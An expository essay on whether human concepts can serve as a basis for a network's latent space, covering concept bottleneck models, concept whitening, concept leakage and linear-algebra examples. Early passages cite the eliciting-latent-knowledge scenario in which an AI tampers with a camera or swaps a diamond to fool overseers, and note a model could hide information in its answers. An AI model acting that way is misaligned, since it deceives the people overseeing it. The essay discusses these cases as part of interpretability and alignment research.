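# Whether human concepts can form a basis for a model's latent space

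## What it would mean for human concepts to be a basis

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bedroom", through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, that each produce one number, called an activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, are the coordinates of a point in the layer's latent space, which has one dimension for each unit. Every input becomes one point in this space, and in a network where each layer feeds only into the next, the later layers compute their results from that point alone.

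Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses what its activations stand for. Someone who inspects a layer of 500 units sees 500 numbers and can't tell which of them, if any, relate to lamps. Researchers who study trained models would like to replace those numbers with amounts of named concepts, such as lamp, bed and curtain. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal case, a latent space whose axes are named "lamp", "bed", "nightstand" and "curtain". A person could then see that the network had classified a picture as a bedroom because the picture contained a bed and a lamp.

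A human concept is a category, property or relation that people have a word for and can apply to cases. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviewed more than thirty methods for locating such concepts in image networks. The concepts include whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours, and features of a scene such as rain. Each method looks only for the concepts on a finite list, called a concept vocabulary, usually one for which somebody has already labelled examples. A finding about "human concepts" in a latent space is therefore nearly always a finding about one such list, and that list can leave out important concepts. Rudin and colleagues note that researchers in medical work mostly use the clinical attributes that a dataset already contains, and that in one dataset those attributes may have lacked the key concept that a network used to classify lesions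 as malignant.

### Where the question comes from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI safety report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people judge best. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce footage that looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. To predict that footage correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report such facts when someone asks a plain question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

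Christiano and colleagues worry that a model's picture of the world may not consist of human concepts at all, a situation they call ontology mismatch. They accept that if one neuron stood for the diamond's presence, an inspector could simply look at it. But a model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, though the researchers consider such a clean mismatch unlikely. It might also forecast events from principles of social change that never refer to individual people. They worry most about messy structure that nobody would recognise as an abstraction. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* includes a hard case in which a single human variable depends on a fixed fraction of all the model's variables, however many there are.

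One response is to design the model so that the mismatch can't arise. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022), in *ELK contest submission*, proposed an architecture in which the model can predict the video only through questions and answers in natural language, so its understanding has to pass through human concepts. They conceded that this restriction could make the model less competitive, and that the model could hide extra information in the answers. A stricter scheme gives every named concept its own latent variable. Concept bottleneck models do this by training each unit of one layer to match one label. Critics reply that nobody can do this properly, because human concepts are too numerous and too entangled to form a basis. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "basis" means.

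### Spanning, independence and bases

Suppose that each concept in a vocabulary has a vector in the latent space, an arrow from the origin with a direction and a length. Call these vectors c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ. To describe a state x in terms of the concepts is to write it as a weighted sum,

x = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ,

and to read each weight, or coordinate, as the amount of that concept in the state.

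The concept vectors span the space if every point in it has at least one description of this kind. They are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If they are independent, no point has more than one description. If two different lists of weights gave the same point, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum equal to zero in which some weight is not zero, and the vector with that weight would be a weighted sum of the others. A basis both spans the space and is linearly independent, so every point has exactly one description. Every basis has as many vectors as the space has dimensions, so a basis of a 500-dimensional latent space has exactly 500 vectors. A set that spans the space but has more vectors than dimensions is overcomplete. It is not linearly independent, and every point has infinitely many descriptions.

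A basis also makes it possible to edit one concept without changing the coordinates of the others. Adding a small multiple of the "lamp" vector to a state raises the lamp coordinate by that amount and leaves every other coordinate unchanged.

The smallest useful example of what goes wrong without a basis needs only a flat plane and three vectors of length one, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

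v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of them would be a basis. The three together are overcomplete, and they sum to zero. Adding the same number t to all three coordinates therefore changes nothing:

(a₁ + t)v₁ + (a₂ + t)v₂ + (a₃ + t)v₃ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + t(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃.

Suppose the vectors "lamp", "bed" and "curtain" lie in a plane and sum to zero, with lamp at (1, 0). The point (1, 0) can then be correctly described as lamp 1, bed 0, curtain 0, as lamp 0, bed −1, curtain −1, or as lamp 3, bed 2, curtain 2. Because the bed coefficient can be 0, −1 or 2 for the same point, an inspector can't use it to determine whether the state contains a bed.

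An extra rule can pick out one description. Choosing the fewest nonzero coordinates gives (1, 0, 0), while choosing the smallest sum of squares gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Bed changes from absent to slightly negative even though the point is the same, so part of the reading comes from the rule, and the choice of rule has to be justified. Knowledge about the concepts can justify it. If each concept can only be wholly present or wholly absent, the coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the eight combinations land on seven different points. Only "none of them" and "all of them" coincide, at the origin.

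A second way to read a concept is to take the dot product of its vector with the state, which measures how far the state extends in the vector's direction. In many of the methods that Schwalbe reviews, researchers find this vector by training a simple classifier to separate states with the concept from states without it. The vector is the arrow at right angles to the dividing surface. A dot product has one value whether or not the vectors form a basis. For the point (1, 0), the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. But because the three vectors sum to zero, the three readings sum to zero at every point of the plane, so nobody can raise the lamp reading while the other two stay fixed. With the extra vector, the same state can be composed from the concepts in more than one way, and the readings cannot be varied one at a time.

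### When reading a state is ill-posed

Following Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Recovering a state's coordinates from the state and the concept vectors can fail each of the three.

Existence fails when the concept vectors do not span the space. For example, two concept vectors in a three-dimensional space span at most a plane, and a state outside that plane has no exact description in terms of them. Engineers often face this problem. Concept whitening, a technique that Rudin and colleagues discuss, aligns some axes of a layer with chosen concepts and leaves a group of neurons unconstrained to represent the information those concepts don't capture.

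Uniqueness fails for the three vectors in the plane.

Stability can fail in practice even for a basis. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are linearly independent but point in nearly the same direction, as vectors for "sofa" and "armchair" conceivably might. The state (1, 0) has coordinates sofa 1, armchair 0. Shifting the state by one hundredth, to (1, 0.01), changes them to sofa 0, armchair 1. Coordinates in a finite basis always vary continuously with the state, so this basis technically passes Hadamard's test. But the coordinates are unreliable because the basis magnifies small errors by a factor of 100, and activations in a real network contain plenty of small variation unrelated to either concept.

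An ill-posed problem can still have a useful solution if we add assumptions. Reconstructing images of the body from X-ray measurements is a standard example of an ill-posed problem, and radiologists can rely on the results because engineers add assumptions about what such images look like. A critic who shows that reading off concepts is ill-posed has therefore shown that the reading depends on further assumptions, but whether good ones are available remains an open question.

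### Three different claims

People who say that human concepts do or do not form a basis often conflate a claim about vectors, a claim about which values can occur together, and a claim about what the vocabulary leaves out.

The claim about vectors is that concept directions span the latent space and are linearly independent. This condition alone is easy to meet, since almost any 500 vectors drawn at random in a 500-dimensional space form a basis, and each could be labeled with an English noun. Every state would then have a unique description in those nouns, but we would learn nothing about lamps from the number beside "lamp". Matching each coordinate to its concept is harder. Rudin and colleagues require that all of a layer's information about a concept pass through that concept's neuron. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. They reproduce a case in which one neuron of a standard image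 network responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Training a good detector for each concept is not enough either, because the detectors can all be accurate while their activations remain correlated. A detector may also target the wrong feature, since the network may need only a lamp's light and not its body.

The claim about values is that concepts behave as independent variables. The simplest version is free variation, which means that any concept in the set can change its value while all the others keep theirs. Neither free variation nor linear independence implies the other. The axes for "rain" and "cloud" could be at a right angle, and still almost no photograph would show rain from a clear sky. Conversely, suppose three concepts, each present or absent, contribute 1, 2 and 4 units along a single axis. Their vectors are parallel, but each of the eight combinations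 gives a different total from 0 to 7, so the concepts vary freely and an inspector can recover each of them. Statistical independence, where the value of one concept gives no information about another, is stronger than free variation, and concepts in human vocabularies seldom have it. Schwalbe contrasts methods that search for independent factors without human labels, which may find factors people have no word for, with bottleneck models, whose labelled concepts are interpretable but often not independent.

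A set of named concepts is complete if it captures everything in the state that the network uses. An overcomplete vocabulary, like the three vectors in the plane, can be complete without being a basis. Twenty concepts can have well-separated axes in a 500-dimensional space and still leave 480 dimensions unnamed. Rudin and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily write down a comprehensive set of human-interpretable concepts, or even find a way to parameterise one. They added that such a set would need a hierarchy, because a network's early layers represent colours and textures while its later layers represent objects and weather.

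A method can need one of these properties and do without the others. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers to questions that people already understand, and they are content for a model to represent other things that no human vocabulary covers, so completeness is more than they ask for. They do not need an axis for each concept either. In one of their illustrations a model has a separate variable for every position in space, recording what is there, and no variable for "where the diamond is", which people think of in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A short procedure that checks each position recovers the human answer. (Training a model to carry out that translation, when it could instead learn to give whatever answer people would believe, is a further difficulty.)

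The standard objection to using human concepts as a basis combines two separate claims. The first is that there are too many concepts. This concerns the number of vectors, so it has force only once someone has fixed both the vocabulary and the size of the layer. The second is that concepts depend on one another, so they can't vary freely. This can be true even if the concepts' vectors form a basis.

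### The positions in dispute

The main positions on the question are these, and several of them are compatible:

- One latent variable for each concept is workable and worth having, provided that people first settle on a limited vocabulary.
- Human concepts are too numerous, and constrain one another's values too much, to serve as a basis.
- Concepts take part of their meaning from one another and from relations between things, so a number on an isolated axis cannot capture them.
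- Each concept can keep a direction of its own in an overcomplete set, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large stock), and only independence has to go.
- A concept needs more room than a single direction offers, and its proper counterpart is a subspace, a block of latent variables or a region.
- Concepts form a lattice, an ordering from general to specific, and a map of a model's latent space should preserve that ordering.
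- Concepts and latent units correspond many to many, so that one concept may involve several units and one unit several concepts.
- Truthful answers to the questions people care about require only a partial map, and the lack of a basis may then do little harm.

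## The case for one latent variable per human concept

People who favour one latent variable per concept usually begin by arguing that users should be able to question and correct a model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a radiologist working with a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. She may want to know whether a severe grade came from a narrow joint space. She may also notice that the network has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, and want to correct the mistake and get a new grade. A standard network computes the grade directly from the pixels and gives her no way to do either. If a single unit holds the value for bone spurs, and the later layers get all their information about spurs from that unit, she can compare the value with the X-ray, overwrite it and see how the grade changes.

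The alternative is to train an ordinary network and look for the concepts afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of activations. On a set of bird photographs, the probes got 9.3% of the birds' attributes wrong, while networks built around those attributes got just over 3% wrong. Even with an accurate probe, researchers would still not know how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes.

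Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give a geometric reason for the difficulty. Some methods represent a concept by the direction from the origin to its examples. If all of a layer's states lie far from the origin on one side, these directions will be similar for every concept. Subtracting the mean fixes this, but the states may still form a long, thin cloud in which examples of two unrelated concepts lie in much the same direction. In a standard network, Chen and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 between images of different concepts, where 1 means their states lie in the same direction and 0 means they are at a right angle. Ordinary training has no term that lowers this similarity, so reading concepts from a finished network depends partly on luck.

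### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit for each of k chosen concepts. The network up to this layer is a function g from an image x to k concept values, and the rest is a function f from those values to the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the model can use only the information about the image that the k values contain. Each training image is labelled with the correct answer and a value for every concept, and training penalises the difference between each unit's value and its concept's label.

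There are several ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g separately learns to predict them. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its errors. In joint training, both learn at once, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the answer.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. The first was grading knees from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as joint-space narrowing. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

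| Training | Typical error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee images, but on bird images it lowered it by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. These figures are for image networks from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, they weakened the impression, left by earlier and simpler models, that using named concepts had to make a model much less accurate.

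Correcting a model's predicted concepts also improved its grades. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the predicted values of two concepts with the true ones, and the typical error in grading knees fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with very little weight on the concept labels, correcting its concepts made its grades slightly less accurate. The model's units no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

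The named layer also gave some protection against misleading cues. In one test, each bird species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different type during testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to many species sharing attributes such as black wings, so that each attribute appears against many backgrounds. The method's main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

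### Concept whitening

In concept whitening, Chen and colleagues assign concepts to only some of a layer's axes and let the others carry information too. To line up the named axes with their concepts, they first subtract the mean state. Then they multiply the states by a matrix W for which WᵀW is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of axes varies together. This step, called whitening, gives every axis the same spread and leaves no two axes correlated.

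Whitened states stay whitened under any rotation, so the first step leaves the direction of the axes open. Chen and colleagues use that freedom to attach the names. They collect example images for each concept, if need be from a separate dataset, and look for the rotation that gives the examples of the j-th concept the highest average value along the j-th axis. The network trains on its main task with the rotation fixed, and after every twenty batches of images the rotation gets an update. The finished axes are at right angles to each other, so they are a basis in the strict sense. (Right angles are an awkward fit for concepts that tend to occur together, such as beds and pillows.)

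With seven named concepts, the similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. On Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, the accuracy of four standard networks rose or fell by less than one percentage point after one more pass through the training data. Those runs, also from 2020, used only three named concepts each, though Chen and colleagues report that other numbers of concepts made little difference.

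However, an axis may not represent the concept it is named after, so its label alone can mislead users. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object against a blue background. A layer that early is too simple to represent airplanes, so the rotation aligned the axis with the closest feature available.

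### When a name can safely pass to a latent

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) proposes a standard for deciding when a latent can be named after a human concept. In the game it describes, factors in the world, such as an object's shape, size and colour, produce an image, and the network turns the image into latents. A person has a knob for each factor she understands and watches how the latents change as she turns the knobs. If she can work out which latent goes with which knob, she can give each latent the name of its knob. In the simplest version, each factor can change without changing the others, though the factors may still be correlated in the training data.

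Names then transfer safely on two conditions. Each named latent must respond to only one factor: while that factor stays fixed, the latent stays fixed, whatever happens to the other factors. It must also respond monotonically, meaning that raising the factor always raises the latent or always lowers it, on average over any noise. In symbols, the latent Mⱼ has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ),

where Gᵢ is the one factor it depends on, Nⱼ is noise, and μⱼ on average either always rises or always falls as Gᵢ rises. Every factor that the person understands needs at least one latent but may have several, as when one latent gives a temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit. The standard is therefore a little looser than a one-to-one map.

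Researchers call latents that meet the first condition disentangled, and they have often linked disentanglement to interpretability, but disentanglement alone is not enough to make a latent interpretable. Suppose that a latent depends only on an object's size, and that for sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 it takes the values 3, 1, 4 and 2. The latent is disentangled, but as the size increases, its value falls, rises and falls again, so a person can't tell from a rise or fall in the value whether the object has grown or shrunk. If the four values were 1, 0, 0 and 1, the smallest and largest objects would have the same value. The second condition rules out both cases.

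The standard depends on the person, because it concerns the factors she understands. Marconato and colleagues note that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which a patient does not understand. They also extend the standard to concepts that take several numbers to describe, such as a position, by matching latents to factors in blocks.

### Concept leakage

Koh and colleagues judged each unit by how accurately it predicted its concept label. A unit can predict its label accurately and still violate the first condition, because it may also respond to things other than its concept. This problem, called concept leakage, has become the main technical objection to bottleneck models.

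Marconato and colleagues illustrate this by training a network on pictures of a sprite, a simple white shape on a black background. The network learns to predict the sprite's shape and size from complete labels, but it isn't trained to predict position. They then freeze the network and train a classifier to decide, from the shape and size latents alone, whether the sprite is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size have no bearing on the answer, so if the classifier does better than guessing, the latents also contain information about position.

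The same researchers had already run a test of this kind in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022). They trained a bottleneck model on sprites near the middle of the picture and tested it on sprites elsewhere. Leakage was 80%, on a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means perfect accuracy.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in handwritten digits. A model with two latents, "is a 4" and "is a 5", used them to predict whether digits were odd or even in images that contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both concept questions was always no, so the concepts could not help, and the model should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The researchers had trained the concept part before introducing the odd-or-even task, so the task cannot have shaped the latents.

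A concept label is yes or no, but the latent's value is continuous and depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between the two. If the concept is "is a 4", the label is no for both a 9 and a 0, but the latent's value may differ between them because a 9 can look more like a 4. A later layer can use such differences for another purpose.

Leakage gets worse when the model has no latent for a relevant concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, with an answer that was "yes" whenever at least two of the concepts were. They gave the model latents for only two. A classifier with the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two latents must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled latent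 did not reliably remove that information from the other two. Concept whitening did not stop leakage either, because it removes correlation, which measures only straight-line relationships. For example, if x is equally likely to be positive or negative, x and x² can be uncorrelated even though x determines x².

Leakage undermines both checking and correcting. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the latent for "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts do not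 cover, so training may push that information into the latent for tumour grade. A clinician who corrected the grade would then also change the model's evidence of spread, with no way of knowing it.

### Replies to the leakage objection

One response is to measure leakage, so that developers can choose models with little of it. Parisini and colleagues define two scores. The concepts-task score compares how much a latent reveals about the final answer with how much the true concept does. The interconcept score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Both scores count only the excess, so a latent for rain isn't penalized just because rain and cloud occur together. The two scores strongly predicted differences in how models performed after people corrected their concepts.

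Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: concept values that have room for extra information, incomplete concept lists, a final part of the model that is wrong for the task, and too little weight on the concept labels. A blunt remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final part uses it. In their view, a model that does this cannot leak at all if its two parts are trained independently. Rounding does stop a single concept from expressing degrees, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded concepts with no meaning could together capture a surprising amount about the images. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports less leakage when the model is restricted to a specified structure of links among the concepts and between concepts and answers.

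Marconato and colleagues' GlanceNets instead reject any input too unlike their training data. Leakage fell from about 28% to about 2% in the digit test and became negligible in the sprite test. A version with the same disentangled latents but no rejection step leaked about 30% in the digit test and 98% in the sprite test. The reduction therefore came from rejecting inputs, and the latents still carried the extra information. Rejection is useful protection against unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prevent leakage on familiar ones.

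Low scores also need careful reading, because a model whose concepts leak little may not use them to make its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four designs, each trained once. On the concepts-task score, a plain bottleneck model got 0.052 and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, got 0.098. The higher score fits the argument of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such vectors tend to amplify leakage. The model with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts.

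A more radical reply is that some leakage is welcome. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable, but accepts that extra information about the task can be useful when the concept list is incomplete, if that information is well controlled. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, which makes a strict bottleneck too inaccurate to use. In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as accurately.

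Such a model might ignore its named units. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong answers given when all the concepts are set to their true values, which rewards the model for using them. Correcting concepts then improved the model's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the strict model. Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

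This seems a good answer for someone who wants to check and correct the named concepts, but it gives up the idea that those concepts account for the whole prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its answers either, and is less accurate. That reply is fair for classifying birds, but less reassuring to someone who, like Christiano and colleagues, wants to learn whether a camera has been tampered with, because the 500 unnamed units could encode the tampering without anyone noticing.

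### Anchoring a few chosen concepts

If part of the space will go unnamed anyway, developers could name only the concepts they most need to watch. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fix the positions of a few concepts during training and let the network arrange the rest. They note that researchers have found millions of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that only a small share of these concern safety. They argue that reserving positions for a handful of such concepts should not interfere with what the model learns in general.

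The method rescales every state z to length one, so the states lie on a sphere, and penalises states that bunch together. It assigns each concept a direction v in advance. Examples labelled with the concept incur a penalty of 1 − z·v, which is zero when z points exactly along v. Unlabelled examples don't incur this penalty, so very few labels are enough.

Fraser and Wielopolski tried this on autoencoders, networks that squeeze an input through a small layer and then reconstruct it. The inputs were colours, each given by three numbers, and they anchored the concept "red" to the first axis. About 83 of 96,064 training examples were labelled red. When they removed each state's component along the red axis, the reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 that outputting mid-grey would give. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed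 at 0.00.

Permanently deleting the axis, by setting its weights to zero, destroyed red as intended but damaged cyan, the opposite colour, just as much. Training had pulled the red examples towards the axis but had not kept other colours off it. Fraser and Wielopolski then added penalties that pushed all samples away from the axis, strongly at first and more weakly later so that the labelled red examples could settle there. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact. This supports Marconato and colleagues' first condition, that a named axis is safe to edit only if nothing else depends on it.

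The tests used very small models, with latent spaces of four or five dimensions and hidden layers of 10 or 16 units. The published figures come from models chosen from 60 training runs, partly for how selective the edits were, and the selectivity of permanent deletion varied a good deal between runs. Red is also an unusually easy concept, because a colour's redness can be calculated from the three numbers that define it. Deception would be much harder to anchor in a language model, where people may disagree about the examples and related information could end up in thousands of other dimensions.

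## The first objection: human concepts are too many and depend on one another

A network trained on colours can easily have an axis for "red", but critics of one latent per concept are concerned with a much larger vocabulary. Their objection has two premises, which rule out different things: the concepts are too many, and they depend on one another.

### Counting concepts against dimensions

WordNet, a lexical database of English, gives a rough idea of how many concepts people have words for. It groups words that share a meaning into sets called synsets, each "expressing a distinct concept", according to the project's description quoted on the Association for Computational Linguistics page *WordNet*. Open English Wordnet, a free database of the same kind, has 120,564 synsets. WordNet 3.0, an older release, has 117,659, of which 82,115 are nouns, according to openSUSE's *wnstats*.

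The layers of current language models are much narrower than that. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the list has 7,168 entries, according to the model card *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same width for the larger of its two models and 4,096 for the smaller. The larger DeepSeek model also passes a state four times as wide from layer to layer, but that state's 28,672 entries are still less than a quarter of the number of synsets.

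A set with more vectors than dimensions can't be linearly independent. If every WordNet synset had a vector in a layer of 7,168 dimensions, at least 113,396 of the vectors would be weighted sums of the others. The inventory would have to shrink by 94% before all its vectors could be independent. WordNet is a crude inventory because it separates word senses that few inspectors would care about, but it also leaves out most of what people express by combining words, such as "diamond inside the vault". *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that one concept can have different directions depending on which opposite a researcher contrasts it with.

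This result applies to one layer at a time. Kimi K3's 93 layers together produce 666,624 numbers for each token, more than five per synset, although later layers compute their numbers from earlier ones. Each concept can still have its own direction, which is all that an overcomplete dictionary offers, but the concepts cannot all be controlled separately, just as the three vectors in the plane cannot.

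The usual reply is that an engineer could keep 7,168 linearly independent concepts and drop the rest, because any set of vectors that spans a space contains a basis. But the states still contain the dropped concepts, and the amount of a kept concept in a state can depend on which others she kept. For example, suppose the vectors for lamp, bed and curtain sum to zero. If she keeps lamp and bed, a state that consists only of curtain has the coordinates lamp −1, bed −1. If she keeps lamp and curtain, the same state has the coordinates lamp 0, curtain 1.

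The counting argument does not apply to a much smaller vocabulary. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions has almost four for each concept. Critics of a list this size have to rely on the dependence between concepts.

### Three kinds of independence

In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish statistical independence from free variation, which researchers often treat as the same property. Suppose a collection has 45 photographs of cows on grass, 5 of cows on sand, 5 of camels on grass and 45 of camels on sand. Grass appears in half of all the photographs but in 90% of those with cows, so "cow" and "grass" are not statistically independent. They still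 vary freely, because all four combinations occur.

Roth and colleagues call this second property factorized support, meaning that the factors can take any combination of the values they can take individually. This amounts to free variation, because if each concept can always change while the others stay fixed, changing them one at a time leads to every combination.

Linear independence can apply to the values of concepts as well as to the vectors that a network assigns to them. For values, it means that no concept's value is the same weighted sum of the others in every case. This is the weakest of the three properties. Concepts that vary freely always have it, because changing one concept alone changes any weighted sum that gives it a nonzero weight, so no such sum can be zero in every case.

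| Concepts | Statistically independent | Vary freely | Linearly independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on one coin, heads on another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cow, grass | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mammal, dog | No | No | Yes |
| Animal, vertebrate, invertebrate | No | No | No |

Correlation between concepts seems manageable as long as no combination of their values is impossible. Roth and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that encourages latents to vary freely. For each pair of latents, the method takes the values found in a batch of examples and combines every value of one latent with every value of the other. It then measures how far each combination lies from the nearest actual example and penalises the largest gap. In tests with more than 20,000 models, this improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over methods that assume statistical independence.

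The penalty makes sense only if the missing combinations are possible. Applied to "dog" and "mammal", it would push the network to allow for a dog that is not a mammal. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that if variables do not influence one another, and no common cause makes any of their values impossible, then every combination of their values must be possible. Concepts can't meet that requirement if one entails another.

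### What entailment rules out

The concepts animal, mammal, dog and cat each either apply to a given thing or don't, which makes 16 combinations of yes and no. But every dog and every cat is a mammal, every mammal is an animal, and nothing is both a dog and a cat, so only five of these combinations can occur.

| Example | Animal | Mammal | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
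| A trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These concepts can't vary freely. If all 16 combinations were possible, 32 pairs would differ in a single concept. Here only four do: stone and trout, trout and horse, horse and dog, and horse and cat. The simplest version of Marconato and colleagues' naming game requires concepts that can each be changed separately, but "mammal" can't be, because nothing can be a dog without being a mammal.

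The four concepts are still linearly independent. Suppose that a weighted sum of them, with weights a, m, d and c, is zero in all five cases. The trout gives a = 0. The horse gives a + m = 0, so m = 0. The dog then gives d = 0, and the cat gives c = 0. The concepts could therefore form a basis for a four-dimensional space. If a network built each state by adding the vectors of the concepts that apply, a researcher could find those vectors by subtraction. The horse's state minus the trout's would be the vector for "mammal", and the dog's minus the horse's would be the vector for "dog".

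Such a basis is good for reading states but less good for editing them. Subtracting the "mammal" vector from the dog's state gives animal 1, mammal 0, dog 1, cat 0. That point exists in the latent space, but no input produces it, and the later layers were not trained on anything like it.

A richer vocabulary also loses linear independence. The concept "mammal that is neither dog nor cat" has the value 1 for the horse and 0 for everything else in the table, so it equals mammal − dog − cat. This must happen whenever a vocabulary has more concepts than there are cases. Five cases allow 32 different yes-or-no concepts, but at most five of them can be linearly independent. It also happens in ordinary English, where animal = vertebrate + invertebrate because every animal is one or the other.

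Logical dependence doesn't always produce a sum like this. Whether a thing is black and whether it is a cat together determine whether it is a black cat, but the value of "black cat" is the product of the other two values. The three concepts are linearly independent as long as there are black cats, cats that aren't black, and black things that aren't cats.

Even when the values do add up exactly, a network may assign linearly independent vectors to the concepts, such as three perpendicular vectors for "animal", "vertebrate" and "invertebrate". But nobody could work out those vectors from the network's states, because adding any vector t to the vector for "animal" and subtracting t from the other two leaves every state unchanged. Each animal's state gains t once and loses it once.

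Dependence between concepts rules out treating them as independent variables even when there are only two, such as "mammal" and "dog", because every dog is a mammal. It threatens a linear basis only if the vocabulary also contains concepts whose values are related by an exact linear equation.

### Concepts that nearly coincide

As the sofa and armchair vectors showed, a basis of nearly parallel vectors can magnify small errors, by an amount that depends on the cosine between the vectors. Let u and w be unit vectors for two concepts, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (about 8 degrees apart). The vector u − w then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. An error of length 0.1 in that direction equals about 0.71 × (u − w), so it adds 0.71 to the u coordinate and subtracts 0.71 from the w coordinate. If the true coordinates are 1 for u and 0 for w, an error of the same size in the opposite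 direction changes them to 0.29 and 0.71.

An error of the same length along u + w changes each coordinate by only 0.05, so the total amount of the two concepts is reliable even though the split between them is not. For two unit vectors with cosine c ≥ 0, the error in the pair of coordinates can be up to 1/√(1 − c) times as long as the error in the state. That factor is 10 when c is 0.99, about 3.2 when c is 0.9, and about 1.4 when c is 0.5.

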